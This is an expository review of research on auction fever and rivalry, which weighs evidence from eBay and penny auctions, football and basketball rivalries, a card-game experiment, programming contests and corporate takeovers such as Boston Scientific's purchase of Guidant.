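However, an auction selects overbidders this strongly only when everyone has the same benchmark, such as a retailer's price. When people value an item differently, someone who values it at $20 and bids $30 has overbid but will lose to a sensible bidder who values it at $50. *When the Economics of a Decision Matters More than the Psychology* (McCarter and Winn, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which only 15.2% of those who overbid won.

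### Inattention, search costs or excitement

Lee and Malmendier thought that many of their bidders had overlooked or forgotten the fixed price, since a bidder who isn't thinking about the retailers will bid up to whatever the game is worth to her. They did not conclude that the bidders had auction fever.

To test this, they reconstructed the list of offers on the site at the time of each bid. The odds that an auction received a bid rose by about 18% for each extra row between it and the nearest fixed-price offer, whether above or below it on the page. When the auction price was already slightly above the retailers' price, each extra row raised the odds by between 40% and 100%.

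Nearby fixed prices affected people's first bids in this way but had no clear effect on their later ones. Lee and Malmendier suggest that people noticed the retailers' price at first and then forgot it. When someone was outbid, eBay sent a message with a link for raising the bid but no link to the other offers.

Excitement could produce the same pattern. A person who badly wants to beat the bidder who has just overtaken her may not care that a cheaper copy is listed one row away. Malhotra's experiment suggests that the wording of these messages matters. All the bidders received an alert, so receiving one can't explain the difference between the two versions. But the competitive wording might have made people less likely to look for alternatives.

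Other details fit the excitement explanation less well. Only about 6% of the Cashflow bids came in the last hour of an auction and 3% in the last five minutes, so most people were under little time pressure when they bid. The winning bids may have come later, however. Winners with little experience of eBay also overpaid about as often (41.7%) as those with more (42.2%).

Quasi-endowment and escalation of commitment do not explain the overpayment any better. On both accounts, people who have spent longer in an auction should be more willing to overpay. But the winners who overpaid had joined an average of 1.27 days before the end, slightly later than the other winners, who had joined an average of 1.52 days before. They had also spent less time in the lead. Malhotra and Murnighan found some support for escalation among the cow bidders, so its effect may depend on the kind of sale.

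The joy of winning is harder to rule out. If nobody valued winning at more than $10, no auction should have ended more than $10 above the fixed price, but over a quarter did. A few people may value it far more than that, though. Lee and Malmendier also point out that a bidder who values winning only in the heat of the auction will bid the same as one who always values it, so prices alone can't distinguish the two.

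Lee and Malmendier surveyed 399 people, mostly Stanford students, of whom 216 had bought something on eBay. Among these buyers, 42% said they had sometimes paid more than they originally planned, and about half of that group later regretted it. So roughly a fifth of the buyers described something close to auction fever. But they were recalling purchases from any time in the past, and some may have regretted the item rather than the bidding.

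Schneider (2016), in a comment on *The Bidder's Curse*, challenged the argument that the Cashflow bidders behaved irrationally. After reanalysing the original data and adding new eBay data, he argued that a condition needed to identify irrational behaviour may not have held, and that the overbidding is consistent with standard economic behaviour if searching for offers is costly.

A buyer who would need several minutes to go through the listings, and expects to save only a dollar or two, may reasonably bid in the first auction she finds and never learn about the retailers. The average overpayment for Cashflow was under $3 even with postage, so even a slightly burdensome search might not have been worthwhile. In a laboratory auction where looking up a posted price took up valuable time, people checked less often and overbid more when they had to give up more to check.

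FORRT's *The Bidder's Curse*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Schneider's comment as a failed replication. That label could mislead, because Schneider agrees that auction prices on eBay often exceed fixed prices but disputes the reason. Malmendier (2016) argued in reply that Schneider's data confirm and complement the original study's main findings, but conceded that neither data set can measure how much of the overbidding comes from search costs and how much from bias.

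Who is right matters little for competitive arousal, because a person can be inattentive or avoid the trouble of searching while calm. Arousal may also narrow attention, but nobody in this dispute measured it or varied the rivalry and time pressure that are supposed to cause it. The eBay data show that people often pay more than they need to, but they provide little evidence that competition is the reason.

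### Higher stakes

A bidder who pays $3 too much for a board game loses little. In *The Rational Irrationality of Auction Fever* (2019), Matthew McCarter and Abel Winn predicted that people would make fewer such mistakes as the cost of making them rose. They drew on the economist Bryan Caplan's theory of rational irrationality, that people indulge their impulses more when they lose little by it.

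McCarter and Winn found the predicted pattern in auctions of Amazon gift cards, in eBay auctions of consumer products and in a laboratory experiment. In their 2013 working paper, which also used sales of animal art, they report that overbids became less frequent and smaller as stakes rose.

The same paper helps explain why overbidding is so common in the laboratory. Most people who overbid there lost, and a losing bid in an ordinary auction costs nothing. McCarter and Winn then compared ordinary ascending auctions with penny auctions, in which even the losers pay to bid. Auction fever occurred in 33% of cases in the ordinary auctions and 12.7% in the penny auctions.

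Part of the research measured stakes by how much the bidder was willing to pay, which is a problem because someone with a high limit is less likely to exceed it for a reason unrelated to self-control. If a type of camera usually sells for about $50, a bidder with a $40 limit will often be tempted to exceed it, while one with a $90 limit hardly ever will. Gift cards offer a better comparison because a $100 card is worth more than a $25 card to almost everybody.

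Lee and Malmendier found no relation between an item's price and how often bidders overbid. There was little overbidding on computer hardware at around $150, while 56% of auctions for exercise machines at around $200 ended above the fixed price. Adam, Ku and Lux also found no clear change in the effect of arousal when they made the jar of coins five times as valuable.

Penny auctions can also be very profitable for the people who run them. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* covers more than 160,000 such auctions that one company ran over four years. In the more than 2,000 auctions with a cash prize, the company took in an average of 204% of the prize's face value.

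This need not contradict McCarter and Winn, who counted how often people exceeded their own limits. If 102 people each plan to spend $2 on a chance at $100, and do so, the company collects $204. Nobody has exceeded a limit, but the bidders as a group have made a bad bargain. Sellers can therefore profit from overbidding even when very few people exceed their limits.

The evidence that auction fever becomes rarer as stakes rise comes from purchases worth tens or hundreds of dollars. It does not establish whether the decline continues, levels off or reverses when the sums are millions of times larger. If the decline holds at that scale, a company deciding whether to spend $10 billion should be less prone to auction fever than someone bidding for a gift card, which would be a serious objection to using small auctions as a model for major decisions.

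Rare mistakes can also be expensive. Suppose people overpay by 10% on a third of their $50 purchases, but on only one in a hundred $1 billion purchases. The average overpayment is about $1.70 per small purchase and $1 million per large one.

Rational irrationality predicts restraint in people who bear the consequences of their own mistakes. An executive who overpays by $100 million loses mostly other people's money, and may personally gain more from winning than she loses by overpaying. Her own stakes could therefore be lower than the size of the deal suggests, unless the board is likely to dismiss her for it.

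In the penny auctions, unlike the ordinary ones, people were more likely to exceed their limits when they valued the item more, because each additional bid seemed small beside the prize. Costanza's formula for the dollar auction implies the same, since a small raise needs only a small chance of success to look worthwhile. High stakes may therefore protect a company less when it commits its money a little at a time than when it has to approve the whole sum at once.

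## Rivalry and risk in sport, programming contests and the laboratory

Most laboratory auctions involve strangers, so research on rivalry as a relationship has relied mostly on sport, where the same competitors meet year after year and the results are public. Some of these studies directly test whether people take more risks against a rival than against an ordinary competitor.

### What makes competitors rivals

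In the autumn of 2005, Kilduff and colleagues asked student sportswriters at 73 American universities to rate how strongly their men's basketball team saw each of the other teams in its conference, or league, as a rival, from 0 (no rivalry) to 10 (fierce rivalry). The final sample had 362 writers covering 71 teams. Writers at the same university mostly agreed. At 11 universities the players and coaches replied too, and their ratings correlated at 0.89 with the writers'.

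Rivalry was partly a response to strong opponents, but it depended more on the particular pairing of teams. Differences in how much rivalry each team attracted explained 26.2% of the variation in the ratings, and the most successful teams attracted the most. The particular pairing explained 50.4%. For example, Oregon State gave the University of Oregon a 10, although it gave its opponents only 5.5 on average and Oregon received only 5.25 on average.

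Rivalry was usually mutual, with some exceptions. Oregon State rated its rivalry with Arizona at 8, while Arizona rated it at 1.75.

Rivalry was strongest between neighbouring teams. Ratings were about 0.4 points lower for each extra 100 miles between two teams' stadiums, and about 2.4 points higher if the teams shared a state. Rivalry was also stronger between teams that had similar records, came from universities of similar academic quality, or had played each other often. Teams that had split their past games evenly were stronger rivals, even after Kilduff and colleagues controlled for the similarity of their overall records. Results over the teams' whole history mattered more than results from the previous three seasons.

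These correlations come from a single survey, and in some cases rivalry may be the cause rather than the effect. Leagues may schedule extra games between existing rivals because fans want to see them. Neighbouring teams also compete for the same recruits and supporters, which gives them more to win or lose. The effect of evenly matched past results is harder to explain in this way, because a close game decades ago doesn't change what either team can win this season.

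### Football teams take slightly more risks against rivals

To and colleagues examined whether rivalry affects risk-taking, using play-by-play records of 2,048 games played between 2002 and 2010 in the National Football League (NFL), the top professional league in American football. They studied two decisions that coaches face repeatedly.

The first comes after a touchdown, which is worth six points. The team can kick for one more point or try for two by moving the ball into the end zone from two yards out. Kicks succeeded 98.56% of the time and two-point attempts 45.68% of the time. A kick was therefore worth 0.99 points on average, while a two-point attempt was worth 0.91 and its result varied much more.

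The second decision comes on fourth down, a team's last chance to complete a ten-yard advance and keep the ball. Teams usually kick, either for a field goal or to send the ball far from their own end zone. A team that "goes for it" keeps the ball if it succeeds, which happened about half the time. If it fails, the opponents take over much closer to scoring.

To and colleagues measured rivalry using NFL.com analysts' list of the ten greatest rivalries, the number of web pages Google found about each pair of teams as rivals, and the votes of 56 fans who had passed a quiz on NFL history. The three measures largely agreed. The percentages below compare pairs on the NFL.com list with all other pairs, after adjusting for factors such as the score, time left, ball position and team quality.

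| Decision | Against other teams | Against rivals | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying for two points after a touchdown | 4.86% | 6.67% | 37% |
| Going for it on fourth down | 12.10% | 12.96% | 7.11% |

The 37% sounds large because two-point attempts are rare. Only about 5% of the decisions came from games between listed rivals. If the adjusted percentages are right, rivalry produced roughly ten extra two-point attempts and fifteen extra fourth-down attempts in the whole data set.

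The effects also disappear in models without team and year fixed effects, which compare each team with its own usual behaviour and allow for changes between seasons. To and colleagues explain that teams and seasons differ a good deal in boldness, which hides the effect of rivalry. This is a sensible reason to use fixed effects, because a raw comparison would be misleading if, for example, cautious teams happened to have the famous rivalries. Still, a small effect that appears only after an adjustment deserves less confidence than one visible in the raw figures.

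Rivals were also not assigned at random. To and colleagues controlled for whether the teams belonged to the same division or conference, where a win may count for more, but not for attendance or publicity. Kilduff and colleagues found that fiercer rivalries in college basketball drew larger crowds. A football coach may therefore be responding to spectators, or to how newspapers will cover a timid defeat, rather than to the opponent.

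The coaches' heart rates are unknown, so the football data can't show that arousal was responsible. To and colleagues report that rivalry had no detectable effect on fourth-down decisions when a team led by 14 points or more, a lead that wins 92% of games, but had a clear effect otherwise. A comfortable lead may have calmed coaches down, or it may have given them no reason to gamble. The pattern did not appear for two-point attempts.

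Teams also faked more field goals against rivals, lining up to kick and then running or passing instead. To and colleagues suggest that rivals know each other's habits and so have more need to surprise each other. Even a calm coach could take more risks for this tactical reason.

### Why more risk may be better football

Coaches may normally be too cautious on fourth down. Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, estimated the average payoffs of kicking and going for it in different situations, and found that teams systematically departed from the choices that would have given them the best chance of winning.

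An article on the mathematics of fourth-down strategy quotes some of his recommendations. At midfield, a team should on average go for it if it needs five yards or less. Even on its own 10-yard line, 90 yards from scoring, it should go for it with three yards or less to gain. In practice, teams almost always kicked on fourth down early in the game.

Teams go for it so seldom that their chances of success are hard to estimate, and they may choose moments when they expect to succeed. But if Romer is broadly right, a coach who goes for it a little more often against a rival may be correcting a mistake. The added risk wouldn't be excessive, because it would serve the goal of winning. To and colleagues don't show whether the extra attempts came in situations where Romer would recommend them, and they found no sign that risky plays succeeded more often against rivals.

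The extra two-point attempts also did little harm. At average success rates, each one lowers a team's expected score by about 0.07 points, so ten would lower its expected total by less than one point over the whole period. A coach who needs exactly two points to tie has good reason to accept that loss.

### A card game against a rival's fan

To and colleagues also ran an experiment at the University of Arizona, whose great rival is Arizona State University. They screened 615 students and invited the 365 who felt both strong school spirit and strong rivalry towards Arizona State. The analysis covers 137 of the 149 who took part.

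Each student came to the laboratory wearing University of Arizona clothing and sat opposite an opponent of the same sex who worked for the researchers. The opponent wore a hat from either Arizona State or the University of Colorado, which played in the same conference as Arizona but had little rivalry with it. Both people then spent five minutes writing about the relationship between their universities.

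They then played a version of the Columbia Card Task, a common laboratory measure of risk-taking. In each of five rounds, the student saw 32 face-down cards and learned that 30 were gain cards and two were loss cards. Each gain card added 10 points. The student could stop at any time and keep the points, but a loss card ended the round and erased all the points earned in it. Whoever scored more over the five rounds would win $1.

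Students facing the Arizona State fan turned over an average total of 80.97 cards in the four rounds analyzed, compared with 69.39 for those facing the Colorado fan, or about 20 cards a round compared with 17. The difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation and is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001).

The students' heart rates rose by about eight beats a minute when they faced a rival and about three when they faced the Colorado fan, compared with a 30-second rest beforehand. Rivalry also made students more likely to describe themselves as concentrating on the success they hoped to achieve (promotion focus), but it had no effect on their concern with avoiding losses (prevention focus).

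Earlier experiments suggest why promotion focus might matter. People given instructions that encouraged it were more willing to say they recognised nonsense words they had not seen, and they tended to favour speed over accuracy. Rivalry may encourage this focus because rivals see each contest as part of a long story, which directs their attention to how they would ideally like the story to end.

In To and colleagues' analysis, heart rate and promotion focus each statistically accounted for part of the link between facing a rival and turning over more cards. Based on the coefficients in their combined model, each accounts for about a fifth of the effect, leaving about three fifths unexplained.

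Skin conductance also rose when people competed against a rival, but it did not predict how many cards they turned over. Results for testosterone and cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, were not significant. To and colleagues mention the hormones only in a footnote and suggest that their influence may be overstated in the literature because of publication bias.

The timing of the measurements makes the two mediators less convincing. The researchers averaged heart rate until the end of the student's turn, so turning over more cards, and risking more points with each one, could itself have raised it. The students answered the questions about promotion focus after the game, which the researchers had arranged for them to win. Taking bold risks and then beating an Arizona State fan may well make a student feel focused on success.

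Random assignment shows that something about the rival condition caused the extra cards, but the conditions differed in the writing task as well as the hat. Writing about a hated rival for five minutes may be exciting regardless of the opponent, much as writing a disagreeable essay raised bids for jars of coins. The experiment could have separated the effect of the writing from that of the opponent by having some students write about Arizona State and then play against a Colorado fan.

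### Whether the extra cards were excessive

Unlike the football decisions, the card game has stated odds, so anyone can work out what a sensible player would do. Suppose a player plans to turn over n cards. The chance that none of them is a loss card is

(32 − n)(31 − n)/992.

If the player avoids both loss cards, the round is worth 10n points. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The average score is therefore

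10n(32 − n)(31 − n)/992.

The expected score is highest, at 46.6 points, when a player aims to turn over 10 or 11 cards. A player who has safely turned over ten cards has 100 points. Of the 22 cards left, 20 would add 10 points and two would lose 100, so the possible gains and losses from the next card balance. After 17 safe cards, 13 of the 15 cards left would add 10 points and two would lose 170, so turning over another card loses 14 points on average.

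However, maximizing points may be the wrong goal, because the $1 went to whoever scored more. The last column of the table gives the chance of beating an opponent who plans ten cards in every round. It assumes the odds are not rigged and counts each tie as half a win.

| Cards planned per round | Chance of no loss card | Average points per round | Standard deviation of points | Chance of winning over five rounds |
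|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 35.4 | 23 | 34% |
| 10 | 47% | 46.6 | 50 | 50% |
| 17 | 21% | 36.0 | 69 | 36% |
| 20 | 13% | 26.6 | 68 | 29% |

Students in both groups chose far too many cards, and those facing a rival chose even more. Given the stated odds, moving from 17 cards to 20 lowers the average score by about a quarter and also makes winning less likely. A reckless opponent would not justify the extra cards, because someone who plans ten cards would beat someone who plans 20 about 71% of the time.

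The spread of possible scores falls slightly between 17 and 20 cards, so the extra cards are a worse bet more than a riskier one. The calculation is approximate because the students chose one card at a time and averaging removes differences between rounds and people.

But the researchers had rigged the odds so that in four of the five rounds, no loss card appeared until the student had turned over 28 cards. They wanted to see how far people would go, and an early loss card would have ended many rounds. In the second round, they placed a loss card right after the fourth card so that students would not become suspicious.

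Someone who turned over 17 cards in each of the other four rounds therefore never saw a loss card. With fair odds, the chance of that would be about one in 500. By the last round, a student might reasonably have concluded that the loss cards tended to come late, which would make turning over 20 cards sensible. The rigging was the same for both groups, so it doesn't explain why they differed at the start. But it could have widened the gap, because students who turned over more cards early on saw more evidence that doing so was safe.

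The cards from the first round alone would be a cleaner test, but To and colleagues report the total for all four.

Students also lost little by making mistakes. A loss card took away only the points from that round, and points mattered only as a way to win $1. *Heterogeneity in Cognitive and Socio-Emotional Functioning in Adolescents* describes the standard version, in which a loss card takes away 250 or 750 points, so even the first card can bring a large loss. A student who enjoyed showing an Arizona State fan some nerve might think it worth a lower chance of winning a dollar. The experiment provides good evidence that facing a rival increased card-turning, but weaker evidence that it made students act against their own considered goals.

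### Competition without a rival

In the experiment by Hangen and colleagues, competing did not increase risk-taking on average. That experiment also used the Columbia Card Task, so a difference in task does not explain why the two experiments had different results.

Everyone in To and colleagues' experiment was competing, and only the opponent's identity varied, whereas Hangen and colleagues compared competitors with people who were not competing. Both findings could be right if, as the opposing-processes account holds, ordinary competition makes some people bolder and others more careful, while a rival makes more of them bold.

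Some details support this idea. Hangen and colleagues found that competitors whose cardiovascular responses suggested challenge took more risks than those whose responses suggested threat. In Arizona, a rival increased the students' focus on gains without increasing their concern about losses. But To and colleagues did not measure challenge and threat in the same way, so the link between the two results is a guess.

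Hangen and colleagues' sample may also have been too small to detect an effect of competition. With 115 people divided equally into two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and it could easily miss a smaller one. Their result makes a large average effect unlikely, but not a modest one.

The researchers in Arizona also invited only students who already felt a strong rivalry. Most of those screened (59%) met both requirements, but a student who cared little about college sports might have treated the two hats alike.

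### Effort and performance

Rivalry can also make people try harder. Kilduff and colleagues studied defence in 563 college basketball games, reasoning that defending depends more on effort than shooting does. When rivalry was one standard deviation stronger, the two teams together blocked 4.47% more shots and scored 1.19% fewer points per 100 possessions. Steals, another sign of active defence, did not clearly increase.

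Lower scores could also mean that excited players were shooting badly. Kilduff and colleagues checked free throws, which nobody is allowed to block, and found no relationship between rivalry and accuracy. This counts against choking under pressure as an explanation, at least on a simple task the players had practised thousands of times.

Runners seem to benefit more from rivalry. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Upside of Rivalry* reports that in a study by Kilduff of 82 runners in 112 races, they ran about 4.92 seconds per kilometre faster when a rival was in the race, or roughly 25 seconds over five kilometres. But runners choose their races, and rivals may enter the same one because it matters to them or because the course is fast, either of which could improve their times.

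Grad, Riedl and Kilduff (2026), in *When Rivalry Backfires*, largely avoided this problem because a computer assigned opponents at random. They studied programming contests on the website Topcoder, using almost 20 years of records for 16,846 programmers. In each contest, the site placed competitors in virtual rooms of about 18 people and gave them 75 minutes to solve three problems, with more points for faster solutions.

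The researchers inferred rivalry from the previous year's records of how often two programmers had shared a room, how often they had finished within eight points of each other, and how many weeks they had spent within ten places of each other on the leaderboard. They then averaged these measures across everyone in the room. By chance, a programmer might face a room full of old opponents one week and strangers the next.

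A one-standard-deviation increase in a room's rivalry raised a programmer's score by an average of 4.32 points, about 2% of the typical score. The effect of the same increase varied widely between people, as shown here.

| Programmer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Highly skilled | 5.5 points higher |
| Average skill | 1.9 points higher |
| Less skilled | 1.6 points lower |
| In danger of losing a status level | 4.6 points lower |

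"Highly skilled" and "less skilled" mean one standard deviation above or below the average, and all these programmers were in the site's upper division. The status levels are colours shown beside a programmer's name, based on past results. Grad and colleagues found that rivalry had no clear additional benefit or harm for programmers close to gaining a level, except in contests with cash prizes, where it helped them.

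The researchers' explanation is that rivalry makes people focus on gains. This matches how skilled programmers already tend to think, but it conflicts with the thinking of someone about to lose a status level, who is trying to avoid mistakes. However, nobody measured the programmers' focus during the contests, and anxiety could have the same effect, especially on people who find the problems hard.

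The rivalry score may also partly reflect familiarity. Of the 43 competitors Grad and colleagues surveyed, 92% said they had recognised others in their room, but only 65% said familiar opponents gave them more energy or made the contest feel more important.

Scores in these contests measure performance rather than willingness to take risks, but one part of the contest does involve a gamble. After the coding phase, competitors have 15 minutes to challenge one another's solutions. Exposing an error earns 50 points and a failed challenge loses 25, so a challenge gains points on average if its chance of success is above one in three. Programmers were slightly more likely to challenge people with whom they had a stronger rivalry. Grad and colleagues interpret this as a sign that rivals attract more attention. It could also mean that people accept worse odds against a rival, which the researchers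 could test by comparing the success rates of challenges against rivals and non-rivals.

In *We Take More Risks When We Compete Against Rivals*, Kilduff, To and colleagues (2018) suggest that managers encourage rivalry in industries that value experimentation and bold moves, such as technology. In their research article the same year, they added that rivalry could be destructive in organisations whose priority is avoiding mistakes. The programming contest results complicate this advice, because they suggest that the effect also depends on who is competing. Even within one company, rivalry might help the best engineers and hurt those struggling to keep up.

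### Honesty

In the early 1990s, British Airways ran a "dirty tricks" campaign against Virgin Atlantic. Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016), in *Whatever It Takes to Win*, recount how the airline stole confidential data and told Virgin's customers that their flights had been cancelled. British Airways had an ordinary commercial reason to want those customers, so the case doesn't show that rivalry caused the misconduct. Showing that would require testing whether people cheat more against a rival when the material rewards are the same.

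Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues found that people behave less ethically when competing against rivals. In records of real contests, unsportsmanlike behaviour was more common between rivals, and in experiments rivalry made people more willing to deceive others and to use unethical tactics in negotiations. The researchers' explanation is that people feel their self-respect and status depend more on the result when they face a rival, so they care more about outperforming the other side and are more willing to cheat to do it.

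Their argument does not need arousal, because even a calm person could weigh the benefits of cheating against the costs. If people do this, and beating a rival is worth more to them than beating another opponent, then some will cheat who otherwise would not. In that respect, rivalry resembles a joy of winning that depends on the opponent.

Cheating is also different from risk-taking, as To and colleagues point out. Many experiments on dishonesty promise anonymity, so people who lie in them are not taking a risk. Outside the laboratory, cheats can get caught. British Airways lost a libel case to Virgin in 1993, so its dishonest campaign against Virgin was also a bad gamble. People who care too much about winning may underestimate the danger of getting caught, but these studies did not test whether rivals do.

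Rivalry may affect people even outside a live contest. In a summary of the research on unethical behaviour, Kilduff and a co-author suggest that reading a news article about a rival company may be enough to make people determined to win at any cost. To and colleagues, however, expect rivalry to affect risk-taking less when people make decisions in advance, because they will be calmer.

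## Company takeovers and product launches against a named competitor

A takeover contest is the closest thing in business to a laboratory auction. Two companies bid for a third, the offers are public, and each bidder knows its rival. But the bidders are experienced, have weeks to decide, and can consult expensive advisers. In the dollar auction, executives escalated about as much as students did, but the prize was CHF 10, so the result is weak evidence of how executives behave when the prize costs billions.

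### The contest for Guidant

In January 2006 the medical-device maker Boston Scientific outbid Johnson & Johnson for Guidant, which made pacemakers and defibrillators, with an offer of about $27 billion. Tully (2006) reconstructed the contest in *The (second) worst deal ever*, a Fortune article based on company filings and more than 15 interviews, almost all anonymous.

Johnson & Johnson agreed in December 2004 to buy Guidant for $76 a share. Three months later, a student died when his Guidant defibrillator short-circuited. Guidant had found the fault three years earlier but had not warned doctors, and it later recalled 290,000 devices. Johnson & Johnson negotiated the price down to $63 a share, and Boston Scientific then made a competing bid.

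| Date | Bidder | Offer per share |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2005 | Johnson & Johnson | $63 (Guidant accepts) |
| 5 December 2005 | Boston Scientific | $72 (announces that it intends to bid) |
| 8 January 2006 | Boston Scientific | $72 (formal offer) |
| 11 January | Johnson & Johnson | $68 |
| 12 January | Boston Scientific | $73 |
| Soon afterwards | Johnson & Johnson | $71 |
| 17 January | Boston Scientific | $80 |

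Guidant's board kept endorsing the lower bid. It wanted a quick sale without a long antitrust review, and a former director told Tully that it also wanted to keep Boston Scientific bidding. On 15 January Boston Scientific's finance chief, Larry Best, argued against another small increase and proposed $80 to end the contest. The company also gave up its main ways out of the deal by promising to complete the purchase whatever regulators demanded and however many more Guidant products failed. It agreed to pay interest for each day after 31 March.

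Johnson & Johnson had a week to respond. Its chief executive reminded the board that even the most optimistic profit forecasts could not justify more than $71, and the company did not bid above that.

In June Boston Scientific issued recalls or warnings on almost 50,000 Guidant devices. By late September its shares had fallen 46% since it announced its bid for Guidant, reducing its market value by $18 billion.

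Malhotra, Ku and Murnighan used the contest as an example of competitive arousal in their 2008 article for executives. It met the conditions in their theory because there was one opponent, the last five offers came within ten days, and investors and the press were watching. The companies had also been feuding since the mid-1990s, when Johnson & Johnson tried to buy Boston Scientific. Boston Scientific's chairman, Pete Nicholas, called the feud "all-out warfare" in 2004, so it was not an explanation invented later for a bad deal.

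But Johnson & Johnson faced the same opponent, deadlines and audience, and it kept to its limit. Tully does not mention Boston Scientific setting a limit beforehand, so his account can't show whether it exceeded one.

The last round of bidding also explains little of the loss. Raising the offer from $72 to $80 a share cost about $2.7 billion, or 15% of the $18 billion. The more expensive mistake was thinking Guidant was worth anywhere near $72 a share. Boston Scientific announced that price before Johnson & Johnson had made any counteroffer, and confirmed it after a month of examining Guidant's problems. The feud may have influenced that judgment, but the excitement of rapid bidding could not have, because that bidding had not started.

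Escalation of commitment doesn't fit this case well either. Johnson & Johnson had spent more than a year on the deal, including ten months persuading regulators to allow it, yet it was the one to quit. A $705 million break-up fee made quitting easier, whereas the runner-up in a dollar auction gets nothing.

### Strategic reasons for the same bids

Malhotra, Ku and Murnighan acknowledge that paying extra to win can make sense, since people enjoy beating rivals and a costly win may bring strategic benefits (quoted in *Don't Win a Pyrrhic Victory*, a 2008 blog post about their article).

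One benefit of an acquisition is keeping the target away from a competitor. *Value-Maximizing Managers, Value-Increasing Mergers and Overbidding* models a company that will be worse off if its competitor makes the acquisition. Suppose Guidant was worth $20 billion to Boston Scientific, and losing it to Johnson & Johnson would have cost Boston Scientific $5 billion in future profits. Buying Guidant for $24 billion would lose $4 billion, which is better than losing $5 billion by staying out, although shareholders would see only the loss from the purchase.

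Boston Scientific had reason to keep Guidant's stent technology from Johnson & Johnson, its main competitor in stents (small tubes that hold arteries open). More than 60% of Boston Scientific's operating profit came from a single stent product, and Guidant was developing a promising stent of its own. But to satisfy regulators, Boston Scientific had to sell Guidant's stent business to Abbott Laboratories, which strengthened another competitor.

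The jump to $80 may have been tactical, because Guidant's board had just preferred a bid $2 below Boston Scientific's, which suggested that another small raise would fail. Deterrence was probably not the main motive. In a model by Dai et al. (2013), the first bidder can offer a high price to discourage a second from spending money on investigating the target, but Johnson & Johnson had already done its research.

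Thirteen analysts made the same mistake. They praised the deal and set an average target of $36 for Boston Scientific's shares, which were worth $15 by the time Tully wrote. The analysts may not have been impartial, but they weren't bidding against Johnson & Johnson, so arousal isn't needed to explain why someone would think the price was reasonable.

Personal rewards also encouraged the executives to complete the deal. In May, before shareholders could tell whether the purchase had been worth making, the board gave large bonuses to six executives who had helped arrange it, including a special package worth about $1.2 million for Best.

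Best argued that critics should wait three or four years before judging the deal. Boston Scientific eventually recovered, and Baeza, Fæste and colleagues include it in a collection of successful turnarounds. The recovery doesn't show that the price was right, because a company can recover after overpaying.

### Overconfidence without a rival

In 1986 the economist Richard Roll proposed the hubris hypothesis, which holds that managers overpay for other companies because they trust their own valuations too much. Suppose a listed company's market price of $50 a share is correct, and several managers make their own estimates, some too high and some too low. Those who estimate $45 do nothing, and those who estimate $60 make an offer. The bids therefore come from the managers who overestimated the company's value the most.

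This is a form of the winner's curse in which the stock market price serves as the other bid, so it can affect a company with no rival. Hubris should also last longer than arousal. Boston Scientific's executives predicted rapid growth after they had won and still defended the purchase months later, which fits hubris better than arousal. However, executives who had just spent $27 billion would be unlikely to express doubts in public.

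Evidence that buyers generally overpay is mixed. *Unravelling bidding strategies in M&A transactions* (2024) reports that about half of acquisitions fail to raise the buyer's share price when announced, but that buyers break even on average. A fall in the share price is also hard to interpret, because an acquisition can reveal that the buyer's existing business is in trouble.

Thirty years after Roll proposed the hypothesis, he and two colleagues developed a more direct test of it in *Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in M&A Contests* (De Bodt, Cousin and Roll, 2016). They start from the fact that a higher bid is more likely to succeed but leaves less profit if it does.

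Suppose a target is worth $100 million to a bidder, and an $80 million offer has a 60% chance of success while a $90 million offer has an 80% chance. If failure costs nothing, the lower offer earns $12 million on average and the higher one $8 million. If failure would cost the bidder $30 million, the lower offer earns nothing on average and the higher one earns $2 million. The best bid therefore depends on how much failure would cost the bidder.

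De Bodt and colleagues applied this reasoning to 1,935 completed US acquisitions and found that bids were too high on average. But they had to take their estimates of the cost of failure from other research, and a company with a dangerous rival might lose much more than the average.

The researchers linked overbidding to conflicts of interest between managers and shareholders. For example, overbidding was greater where the chief executive was harder to remove. It also seemed to be greater among more narcissistic chief executives, as measured by how often they said "I" rather than "we", but with data on only 174 deals the difference could be due to chance. The study did not measure arousal.

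### Winners compared with losers

It is hard to know how a buyer would have done without its acquisition, so *Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2012) uses the losing bidder as a stand-in. The sample covers US takeover contests between 1985 and 2012 in which listed companies competed for the same target, with 112 winners and 121 losers.

"Winning by Losing" focused on the half of takeover contests that lasted longest, from six months to more than two years, because a long contest suggests that either side could have won. In the three years before these contests, winners' and losers' shares performed almost identically. Over the three years after the merger, the winners' shares did much worse than the losers'.

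| Contests | Winners' returns relative to losers' |
|---|---|
| Long US contests | 24 percentage points lower |
| Long US contests confirmed by press reports | 35 points lower |
| International sample | 14 points lower |
| US contests before 2000 | 55 points lower |
| US contests after 2000 | 14 points higher, but not statistically significant |

Because returns were similar beforehand, the comparison is more convincing than one between buyers and companies that never tried to buy anything. Checking whether earlier returns were similar would also be useful in the Guidant case. Between December 2004 and September 2006, Boston Scientific's shares fell 59% while Johnson & Johnson's rose 5%. But Tully's figures imply that Boston Scientific's shares had already fallen about 24% before it announced its bid, so the deal can't explain the whole gap.

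Although losers usually did better in the long contests, winners did better in 34% of them. Winners' returns were about average for the stock market, so the gap arose largely because the losers did unusually well.

This matters because losing a contest might help a company, for instance by leaving its competitor with an expensive target and a lot of debt. The 24-point gap would then overstate how much winning harmed the winners. Malmendier and colleagues think this unlikely because companies would not fight so long for a target they were better off losing. But they are assuming that the bidders understood their own interests, which is part of what the study is meant to test.

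Overpayment probably explains only part of the 24-point gap. The average takeover premium, the amount paid above the target's earlier market value, was about 10% of the winner's market value. Even if the winners got nothing in return for the premium, it would account for less than half of the gap. Overpayment could explain more if the target's market price was already too high.

Winners also took on more debt, while their operating cash flow stayed close to that of the losers. The gap was 56 points after all-cash acquisitions and 20 points after those paid partly in shares, although this difference could be due to chance. Malmendier and colleagues suggest that overconfident managers may prefer to pay cash because they think their shares are worth too much to give away.

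The pattern gives little specific support to competitive arousal. Contests with more than two bidders had about the same result as those with only two, whereas the theory predicts a stronger effect with fewer opponents. The long contests lasted more than a year on average, so they are a poor test of time pressure. The gap also disappeared after 2000, which probably would not have happened if rivalry reliably caused executives to overpay. However, the smaller samples are imprecise, and hostile bids, which had especially poor results, became rarer after the late 1980s.

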